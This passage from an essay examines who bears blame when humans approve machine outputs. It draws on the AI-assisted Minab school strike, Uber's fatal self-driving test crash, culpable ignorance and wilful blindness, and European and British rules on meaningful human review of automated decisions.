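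Early accounts cleared the software. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed those who had spent years compiling target lists and had missed the changes at the site or failed to record them. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at the satellite pictures or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. American officials also told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause.

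In September, Bloomberg published a different account, citing people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the records still labelled the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then recommended attacking it on the first day. Some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The system had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) also lists compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI among the failures Bloomberg's sources described.

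The two accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People made the original error before Maven was involved. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, so the same building might have been destroyed without Maven. But the software seems to have taken an outdated entry from a long list and returned it as a recommendation with coordinates and a priority, and a planner could not have told from the recommendation that the evidence was old.

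Albergotti is probably right about what AI could have caught, and that is a reason to criticize how the military used Maven. The system could have compared old and new pictures or searched for the school's name, but it did not do so in time. A planner who assumed it had made these checks would have trusted its recommendation too much.

This is partly automation bias and partly missing information. A rested expert with only the database entry would have approved the target too. With an internet connection, the same expert might have found the school in minutes, as Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Which failure was more important depends on what CENTCOM's reviewers could open from their desks and how long they had, which only the unpublished inquiry is likely to show.

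It is also unclear how much Claude did. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested the thousand or so targets of the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude doesn't create targets directly, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

### An inquiry without a published report

Within two weeks of the strike, a preliminary inquiry found the United States at fault. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, called the cause a "targeting error". After that, the public learned little from official sources. The Pentagon opened a fuller investigation, and investigators submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April. In May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry was nearly over but had been "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). That may explain why the area was on a target list, but it does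 not explain why a missile hit the school.

In late June, President Donald Trump said he had not read the report and did not think the United States had done it. In July, Senator Schiff's office (2026) published a letter demanding the complete findings for Congress and an unclassified version for the public. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials meant to wait until after the midterm elections to release the report. By 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

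For comparison, when an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained the operation within a month.

The delay may also have affected later strikes. CNN describes a standard three-stage assessment of what a strike hit. Analysts completed two stages within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the DIA normally examines all the available intelligence. Investigators had interviewed people involved in the strike, but CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see the interviews. CNN's sources thought the interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid the same mistake. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the third stage, because agencies with a part in the strike should not investigate it. That is a good reason to keep the DIA from judging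 itself, but it does little to justify withholding an urgent lesson about stale entries from people who were using the same database.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission separately found that two American cruise missiles had hit the school and killed 157 people. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The mission could establish what the missiles hit without access to the targeting files, but it could not question the officer who approved the target.

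### Who could have explained what

The reports so far suggest the questions that a forum could reasonably put to each person in the chain.

| Person | What they reportedly knew | What they could be asked |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst in 2019 | The building was a school | Where did you expect your note to go? |
| Later reviewers of the building | Not public | Which pictures did you see, and why did the entry stay the same? |
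| Staff responsible for the entry | Its military classification | When did you last check it? |
| Commanders who bypassed the warnings | The intelligence was old | Why did you not order a fresh check? |
| The officer who approved the target | Not public | What did you look at, and could you have postponed the strike? |
| Officials in charge of the databases | The systems were old and not all connected | Why did analysts have no route from one to the other? |

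The analyst who had the knowledge apparently had no control over the target list, and the approving officer who controlled it may not have had that knowledge. Knowledge and control are divided in the same way between the matching clerk and the officer who stops the payments. In both cases, each person could point to the other's part of the work.

The commanders who bypassed the warnings are in a different position, if CNN's sources are right. They did not know that the building was a school, but they knew that nobody had checked recently, and they had the authority to order a check. They could explain why they went ahead without one, even if they knew nothing about the analyst's note. They might have a defence, for example that delay would have exposed American forces to attack, but a forum would have to hear that defence in order to weigh it.

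Of the people in the table, the officials in charge of the databases were the furthest removed from the strike, but only they could have fixed the problem for every target at once. They had been able to do so since at least 2020.

### What a human final decision establishes

Less than two weeks after the strike, The Washington Post quoted Cooper as saying that people would always make the "final decisions" about what to attack and when. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call at Minab. The findings were not public, so this was his own assessment, but nothing in the reporting contradicts it.

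If he is right, the software did not launch the missiles by itself, and at least one person could have stopped them, so there is somebody to question. His claim doesn't identify that person. American practice usually requires a three-star commander to approve a target, but The Washington Post could not establish who approved this one. His claim also doesn't show whether that person saw a picture of the building, knew how old the entry was, or spent more than a few seconds on the approval. The Israeli officers in Abraham's account also made the final decision.

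Having a human in the loop can mean little when a machine supplies the facts. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The Maven software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to the survivor, the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians, and it never released the results of a second review. The commander chose to attack, but knew about the vehicle only because software had detected it, and had very little time to find out who was inside.

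International talks on human control have mostly dealt with autonomous weapons, usually understood as those that select and attack targets without further human action. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), governments agreed in Geneva in November to start developing rules for these weapons. An earlier working text for those talks called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". But Lavender and Maven, as their users describe them, only advise people who then decide. Rules that require human control over a weapon might not affect either system unless they also specify what the person must know.

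### Changes since the strike

CENTCOM has changed its procedures, and The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg, reports dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Planners use more public information about civilian life around a target and follow stricter procedures for updating old targets before anyone authorises a strike.

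These changes address the right problem, since they give reviewers grounds they reportedly lacked in February. How much they help will depend on what happens after Maven raises a flag. Commanders reportedly bypassed warnings before the Minab strike, and producing many more warnings may make each one easier to dismiss. Requiring a named officer to record why a strike went ahead despite a flag would be a useful precaution.

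Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative database. If an analyst finds another school on an old base, a person has to change the entry, and every system that relies on the database will treat the school as a military site until someone does.

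## Who is blamed, and when not knowing is an excuse

The public still doesn't know who approved the strike on Minab. Within days of other failures of automated systems, people blamed the person nearest the machine. That person may deserve some of the blame, but may also have had little control or lacked information that others in the organisation had.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that when a complex system fails, its nearest operator can absorb the moral and legal blame, protecting the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash so that the driver doesn't take the full force. Blame can shift this way without anyone planning it. American aviation rules, for example, have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, while software has taken over more and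 more of the flying.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

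Operators don't always take the blame. After the Therac-25 overdoses, the blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the machine's operators had almost no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned, and that the press reported the overdoses only after months of inquiries had traced the fault. It is hard to blame an operator who obviously knew nothing, but easier to blame one who had some information, because outsiders can say afterwards that it should have been enough.

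### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and the software, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

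The federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. With each change it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

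The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait a second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard at all if that could only make a crash less severe. Uber relied on Vasquez to act, but the system was not designed to alert her, according to WAMC's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* (2019).

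A television show streamed to Vasquez's phone for the whole trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to stop.

She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its data showed no activity. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on her company phone while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

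The NTSB also found many problems at Uber. The company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggested that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car, which let it run more cars. Its self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When managers reviewed some between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

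Uber's executives had also received a warning. Five days before Herzberg's death, the operations manager Robbie Miller emailed them that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day in February" and that several backup drivers did not seem properly vetted or trained, according to Corbett's *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (2018). He also proposed bringing back the second operator, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). The executives had little time to act on the email, but they had had months to reconsider the decision about the second operator.

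### Who was prosecuted, and was it fair?

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight had contributed. It states that it does not assign blame, which is a job for prosecutors and courts. In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company, but did not explain why, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

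The NTSB listed more than one duty for the defendant, although a prosecutor told the judge that she "had one job and one job only." One of those duties, recording events on the tablet, required her to look away from the road, but she wasn't doing this just before the crash.

Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She had a brake, a steering wheel and a clear view, she knew what the job was for, and Uber had trained her on the system's limitations. She therefore largely met both the control and knowledge conditions. Visual Expert, a website critical of the case against her, argues that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts its own analysis of how badly people supervise automation. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". But setting up a phone at the start of a trip is different from losing attention after an hour in which nothing happens.

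The stronger complaint is that prosecutors charged only Vasquez. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reports that safety advocates criticised the charge for leaving out her employer and the car's designers. Blame isn't a fixed sum, so holding Uber's managers responsible for removing the second operator would not have made Vasquez any less responsible for looking down.

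Vasquez also didn't know that the software had detected something it could not classify. If it had alerted her at that moment, she would have had 3.5 seconds to look up and begin braking hard enough to stop before reaching Herzberg. Too many alerts would have been easy to ignore, but Uber, unlike Vasquez, could have tried to find a workable compromise.

### Feeling responsible and being responsible

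People's own sense of responsibility is a poor guide to what they deserve, and the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* shows why. The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. In every video, a sound signalled a problem, such as dangerous weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six possible actions or reject them all.

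A simulated AI greyed out actions it had classified as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always among those left. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would have at least one crash to judge.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, and also felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among those with two, four and six actions, so having one alternative was enough to make participants feel more responsible.

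No choice could have prevented the final crash. People with six options felt more responsible for it than people with one, although they had no more control over the result. The researchers gave the groups the same videos and instrument readings, but participants with one option decided faster and may have paid less attention, so perhaps they understood less.

Participants with one option didn't shift the missing responsibility to the developer either, as they rated the developer about the same as the other groups did. The study didn't ask about the organisation that had deployed the drone. It also used novices in a simulation where no one could get hurt, so professionals might respond differently.

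An employer could exploit this result by giving a reviewer "confirm" and "reject" buttons and ignoring every rejection, because the reviewer would probably still feel responsible. The researchers warn designers against such pseudo-choices. In their experiment, participants could always reject all the actions, but they did so in less than 2 percent of decisions, probably because rejecting couldn't save the drone.

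### Why ignorance excuses, and when it doesn't

Blaming someone usually means objecting to how they treated other people's interests. Suppose the matching clerk confirms a false match without knowing that it could stop a payment. The clerk has not chosen to save time at the risk of a stranger's income. If the clerk also had no way to find out about that risk, the decision shows no disregard for anyone's interests, however bad the result.

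Not knowing excuses a person only for what they didn't know. A clerk who confirms a match between two records with different birth dates has done the job badly, whether or not they knew how the match would be used. A clerk who knows that about one match in ten stops a payment isn't excused either, because they know the risk, even if they don't know which matches carry it.

To be an excuse, the ignorance must also have affected what the person did. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle separates people who regret what they did in ignorance from people who don't. If the clerk learns about the stopped payments, shows no regret and keeps confirming doubtful matches, it is hard to believe that ignorance explained the earlier confirmations.

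Aristotle also mentions lawmakers who doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, since the offender could have stayed sober. The philosopher Holly Smith examined ignorance that results from an earlier fault in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). In her example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. The doctor didn't know about the danger, but would have learned of it by reading the latest issue of a medical journal. The doctor's fault was failing to read the journal, which led to the harmful treatment. Smith calls this failure a "benighting act" because it left the doctor ignorant of the danger.

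It is less clear whether the doctor is to blame for the baby's injury as well as for not reading the journal. Another doctor, equally careless but luckier, might skip the same issue and never treat a premature baby. Someone who thinks luck shouldn't affect blame will judge the two alike, but a court that awards damages will look mainly at the injury. The same question arises if two clerks ignore a memo about how matches are used and only one later confirms a false match.

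The philosophers Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen take the argument further. If the doctor did not realise that skipping the journal was risky, the doctor is to blame only if that ignorance also came from an earlier fault. The same test applies to that fault, and so on, until we reach a moment when the doctor knowingly did wrong. Such moments may be rare, so on this view most people who act from ignorance are blameless. William FitzPatrick replies that people can be at fault for not knowing what they could reasonably have been expected to find out, given their abilities and opportunities, even if they never knowingly neglected a duty.

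FitzPatrick's standard is closer to "should have known" in the knowledge condition, and easier for an organisation to apply. What it is reasonable to expect depends on how easy it is to ask, how serious the harm might be, and whether anything suggested a reason to ask.

### Preferring not to know

Some people suspect the truth and deliberately avoid confirming it. American courts call this wilful blindness and often treat it as knowledge. The Supreme Court set out a test for it in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). SEB had patented a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong with no American patent markings and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any American patents, without telling him that it was a copy. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent and reported no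 infringement.

Under the Court's test, a person is wilfully blind if they believe that a fact very probably exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Someone who only knows of a serious risk is reckless, and someone who should have noticed the risk but didn't is negligent. Pentalpha met the test for wilful blindness. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness isn't knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute to cover it.

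*Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), by the economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, tested how readily people avoid information. In the basic version, each student chose between receiving $6 while a stranger received $1 and both receiving $5. Seventy-four percent chose the equal split.

In another version, A still paid the student $6 and B $5, but which option was worse for the stranger was set at random. The student could find out for free by clicking a button. Forty-four percent didn't click. When A was the worse option for the stranger, only 6 of 16 students chose B. Many students who would have shared if they had known the consequences took the extra dollar when they could avoid knowing.

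Those groups were small, but a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues (2023) found similar results across thousands of participants. About 40 percent avoided the information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people simply received it.

People can avoid information without having bad motives. Zachary Grossman (2014) found that 45 percent of participants stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the consequences of their choice, 25 percent when they had to click either way, and 3 percent when they had to click to stay ignorant. Much of the ignorance therefore seems to have come from participants taking whichever option required no click. A company that puts information about how an output will be used behind an optional link can expect many reviewers not to open it, and can still say that all of them had access.

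### Three clerks and one false match

Suppose three clerks at different companies, Anna, Ben and Carla, each confirm a false match after a careful look at the screen, and each match stops somebody's payment.

Anna works through an online platform that hides the client and forbids questions about the project. She couldn't have found out what the matches were for, so she isn't to blame for the stopped payment. But she knows that the purpose is hidden from her, and might wonder whether she should do such work at all. That is a lot to ask of someone like Ismail, Appen's transcriber in the refugee camp. The drone experiment suggests that workers in this position may still feel guilty when they learn the purpose later, but their guilt doesn't show that they did wrong.

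Ben's supervisor would have told him how the matches would be used, but it never occurred to Ben to ask. If the office called the task "data cleaning" and nothing on the screen mentioned benefits, not asking was an ordinary oversight. If one of the columns was headed "current payment", he should have wondered what it was for. His failure to ask is a benighting act, and a serious one, because it affects every match he reviews afterwards. But it contributed to the stopped payment only if the answer would have changed what he did. If his supervisor would have told him to keep confirming anything above 50 percent, asking would not have helped the claimant.

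Carla has seen complaints about stopped payments in the shared inbox and is fairly sure her matches caused them. She sets up a filter to hide the complaints and skips the briefing on how the agency uses its data. She would meet the Supreme Court's test because she believes her matches are stopping payments and acts to avoid confirming it. She deserves about as much blame as if she had known, and may deserve more than a colleague who reads the complaints and struggles with them.

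After the harm, Ben and Carla will both say that nobody told them. A forum can tell them apart only if it has other evidence, such as the email filter or a list of who attended the briefing. Without that evidence, it will excuse Carla if it is lenient and punish Ben if it is strict.

### The manager and the user

The lawyer in the fryer case was also a reviewer. Pentalpha gave him a real task but withheld the most important fact, and then had his approval to rely on. His ignorance may excuse him, but it didn't excuse the company. The Court could see no reason for withholding the fact except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

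A manager who decides what a reviewer sees is in Pentalpha's position, usually with better motives. The manager may have hidden how the matches would be used to protect claimants' privacy or to keep the screen simple. Even then, the manager is responsible for the decisions that depend on the hidden fact, and can't present the clerk's approval as proof that the match was good enough to stop a payment.

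Uber's managers did not hide the purpose of the work from Vasquez, so their fault was closer to Ben's. They rarely looked at recordings that would have shown them how operators behaved, even though they had already caught 18 people using phones. Nothing in the NTSB's findings suggests they avoided the recordings to stay ignorant. But they had more time than Vasquez to think about the danger, and could have reduced it for every car at once.

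The officer who stops the payment knows how the match will be used but sees only that someone confirmed it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how the work of checking moves from people to machines without a matching transfer of accountability. Something similar happens when one person passes the checking to another. The officer may reasonably rely on the clerk's check after finding out what it covers, which would take one telephone call. The officer also knows that a mistake could leave someone without money for food, and so has less excuse than Ben had for not making the call.

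### When nobody seems responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that some harms leave nobody to blame. It is fair to hold a manufacturer responsible for a machine whose behaviour it can predict, but a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen or prevented. In that case, neither of them meets the knowledge condition or the control condition for responsibility. Matthias thought that society must either do without such machines or accept that no one is responsible for some of what they do.

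Deborah Johnson (2015) replied that such a gap depends on human choices. People decide whether to release a machine they can't predict, and they can insist that somebody take responsibility for it first. This also applies to uninformed reviewers, since whoever kept them uninformed can answer for the effects.

The Tempe crash supports Johnson's view. Uber knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks, because it trained its operators to watch for them. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of labels that the software gave Herzberg, but that is no excuse for ignoring a foreseeable kind of error.

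A harder case is one in which nobody meant to keep anyone ignorant, such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining out of the reactor, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. A light on their panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed. They also had to infer the water level from a separate tank, which, as Elish explains, stayed full throughout. The engineers who designed the control room did not intend to mislead the operators and had good reason to avoid it.

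Matthias's argument about learning machines doesn't strictly apply to Three Mile Island, which had none, but the result looks similar. The operators lacked the facts, and the designers were not there. It also doesn't quite work to hold responsible the people who arranged the ignorance, if "arranged" means that they intended it.

The idea of culpable ignorance works better if it covers people who decided what the operators would see and should have found out that this wasn't enough. The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that operators at another plant had earlier made the same mistake with the emergency cooling. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to send operators clear instructions. The company had sent none by the time of the accident, thirteen months later. The organisation's ignorance was culpable,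 and the warning, like the note about the school at Minab, did not reach the people who needed it.

Without the earlier mistake and the memo, it would be much harder to find fault. If the designers had also tested the panel with experienced operators, who had read it correctly every time, Matthias would be right that nobody deserved blame for the misreading. Such cases are probably rarer than organisations claim, because a forum that looks carefully will often find a test nobody ran or a report nobody forwarded.

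Even when no one is to blame, somebody can owe an explanation and compensation. If an agency has told its clerks what the matches are for and tested its procedure properly, a false match between two strangers may be nobody's fault. The agency can still pay back the money and tell the claimant what happened. It then also knows about the problem, so it will have less of an excuse if it happens again.

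## What the law requires before human review counts

European data-protection law gives people extra rights when a machine makes an important decision about them without real human involvement. Most of those rights no longer apply if a person is genuinely involved. Organisations therefore have an incentive to add a reviewer, and the cheapest kind is one who routinely confirms the machine's decisions.

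Suppose the benefits agency stops payments automatically whenever its software finds a match. A claimant whose payment stops can ask for a human to look at the case. If the agency instead has the matching clerk review each match before the payment stops, it can reply that a human has already looked at the case. If the clerk's review is only nominal, the claimant has lost the protection of a later human review and gained very little.

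Courts and regulators try to prevent this by counting human involvement only when it is meaningful. Otherwise, they treat the decision as automated. This standard determines which rules apply to the decision, not whether the reviewer deserves blame, although both questions depend on some of the same facts.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treated this right as a ban that applies even if the person does not invoke it. An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person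 has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The GDPR lets people subject to an automated decision ask about its logic and "envisaged consequences". A claimant may therefore have a legal right to learn what a match leads to, but the GDPR gives no such right to the clerk who confirms the match.

Article 22 doesn't define "solely", but EU regulators said in 2018 guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2021, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). They rejected the literal reading, under which one click by a human would be enough to avoid the article. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant information along with the machine's recommendation.

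A reviewer can probably pass this test without knowing what the output is for. Suppose the agency gives the clerk a working "reject" button, training in comparing records, and the full file on both people. The clerk then has authority, competence and data, but doesn't know what a match leads to.

According to Green, regulators have also warned that a decision may count as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the machine too often. The rate of disagreement is easy to measure, but by itself it is weak evidence of how well someone reviews. If 950 of 1,000 proposed matches are correct, a perfect reviewer rejects the 50 false ones. A reviewer who rejects 50 at random has the same rejection rate, but on average catches only 2.5 false matches and throws out 47.5 good ones. That leaves 95 mistakes, compared with 50 if the reviewer had accepted everything. To tell the two reviewers apart,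 a regulator would have to check which matches each one rejected.

### Uber's reviewers

An appeal court in Amsterdam applied the standard in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and shut out of its app. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that a team in Kraków investigated before anyone lost an account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had and nobody had given the drivers a hearing. The court concluded that the human involvement was little more than symbolic, and ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the decisions.

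Uber had to show that its reviewers in Kraków had played a real part in the decisions, so the judges didn't have to find that any of them was careless. A company that keeps no record of what its reviewers knew or examined will find that difficult to show. Not speaking to the driver also affects a reviewer's grounds for a decision, because the driver might have an innocent explanation for a strange pattern of trips that the reviewer can't supply from the pattern alone.

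In a later case, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating accounts automatically, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, its French counterpart. The fine covered temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent suspensions for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention at all, so it did not have to decide whether a reviewer was only a token. Uber plans to appeal, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

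### When a score is already a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen*, one company produced the output and another used it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and said its clients made the actual decisions.

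If SCHUFA had been right that it made no decision, nobody would have had to explain the score to her. The lender made the decision but generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to tell her. The matching clerk and the officer who stops payments can leave a claimant in the same position.

The CJEU ruled that SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score to decide whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. Even if a bank employee had signed each refusal, the score would have played the determining role.

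A producer's legal duties can therefore depend on how others use its output. The same score might count as a decision when a bank almost always follows it, but only as information when a landlord considers it alongside references and payslips. SCHUFA can't tell which rules apply to its work without finding out how its clients use its scores, and it can no longer avoid the question by saying that the clients make the decision. By the same reasoning, the Dutch benefits agency's selection of a claim for checking might itself count as a decision if it delayed a family's payments for months.

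The CJEU's ruling didn't say what percentage counts as "strongly", and, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, it relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, so another producer could argue that its clients use their own judgement. The ruling also puts the burden on SCHUFA as a company and doesn't require it to tell any particular employee how clients use the scores.

### The British rules since February 2026

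Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, dates the new safeguards to 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Article 22C requires safeguards for all significant automated decisions. The organisation must inform people, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. Article 22D lets the government declare, with Parliament's approval, that a certain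 kind of review does or doesn't count as meaningful.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. British companies may now automate most decisions, so they have less need to pretend that a person reviews them. But a company that claims its human review is meaningful still avoids the four safeguards.

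The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says that a reviewer should review the decision while the review can still affect the result, have the discretion and authority to change it, and take into account the data and factors behind it. The reviewer should also be trained to understand the system's "logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". These requirements apply to every decision, so if a company spot-checks one case in ten, the other nine remain fully automated.

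The guidance also says that a decision can still be solely automated if a person only enters the data and the system makes the decision. If the payment stops automatically after the matching clerk's click, a claimant could argue that the clerk only supplied an input and that no human took part in the decision to stop it. The agency would answer that the clerk could have rejected the match, but this answer would be weaker if the clerk did not know the match would be used to decide about payments.

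One could also argue from the word "risks" that a reviewer must know how the output will be used, since a clerk can hardly understand the risk of a false match without knowing that it may leave someone without income. But the ICO doesn't mention use, and it may have meant only the ways the software can go wrong. In its example of good practice, a manager looks at attendance data and then decides whether to warn an employee for lateness. That manager knows the use because the same person reviews the data and acts on it. The ICO doesn't give an example in which one person reviews an output and another acts on it.

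The guidance was a consultation draft in March 2026, and the law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* said the final version was due later in the year. The ICO contacted more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*.

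British intelligence services have an easier test to meet. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Human involvement doesn't have to be meaningful, so an option to reject decisions might be enough even if nobody ever uses it.

### The duty to inquire

When a British public authority has a meaningful reviewer, the Article 22C safeguards don't apply, but an older duty still does. It comes from a 1976 dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The education minister had approved the council's plan to replace its selective grammar schools, but a newly elected council dropped it. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate with selection, so the minister doubted that the council could select pupils in time and ordered it to carry out the plan.

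Lord Diplock, one of the judges, examined whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had to decide whether it was unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether the selection would be satisfactory. He had also not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

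Both parts of the Tameside test suit the officer who stops benefit payments. The officer presumably has to decide whether the claimant has an undeclared job, and not only answer the easy question of whether someone has confirmed the match. Reasonable steps might then include finding out what the clerk compared. The Tameside duty gives a public authority a reason to find out where an output came from. Producers also have a reason to find out how their output is used, because of *OQ v Land Hessen*.

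Huq argues that an authority that relies on AI should also inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable, and should inquire further the more it relies on the system. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, thinks courts may need a stricter standard for such cases. Huq considers the existing standard sufficient, because information about a system becomes central to a decision that depends heavily on that system.

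The existing standard is lenient. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the court said it is mainly for the authority to decide how far to inquire. Judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied that it knew enough, so an officer who fails to make a sensible telephone call has not necessarily broken the law.

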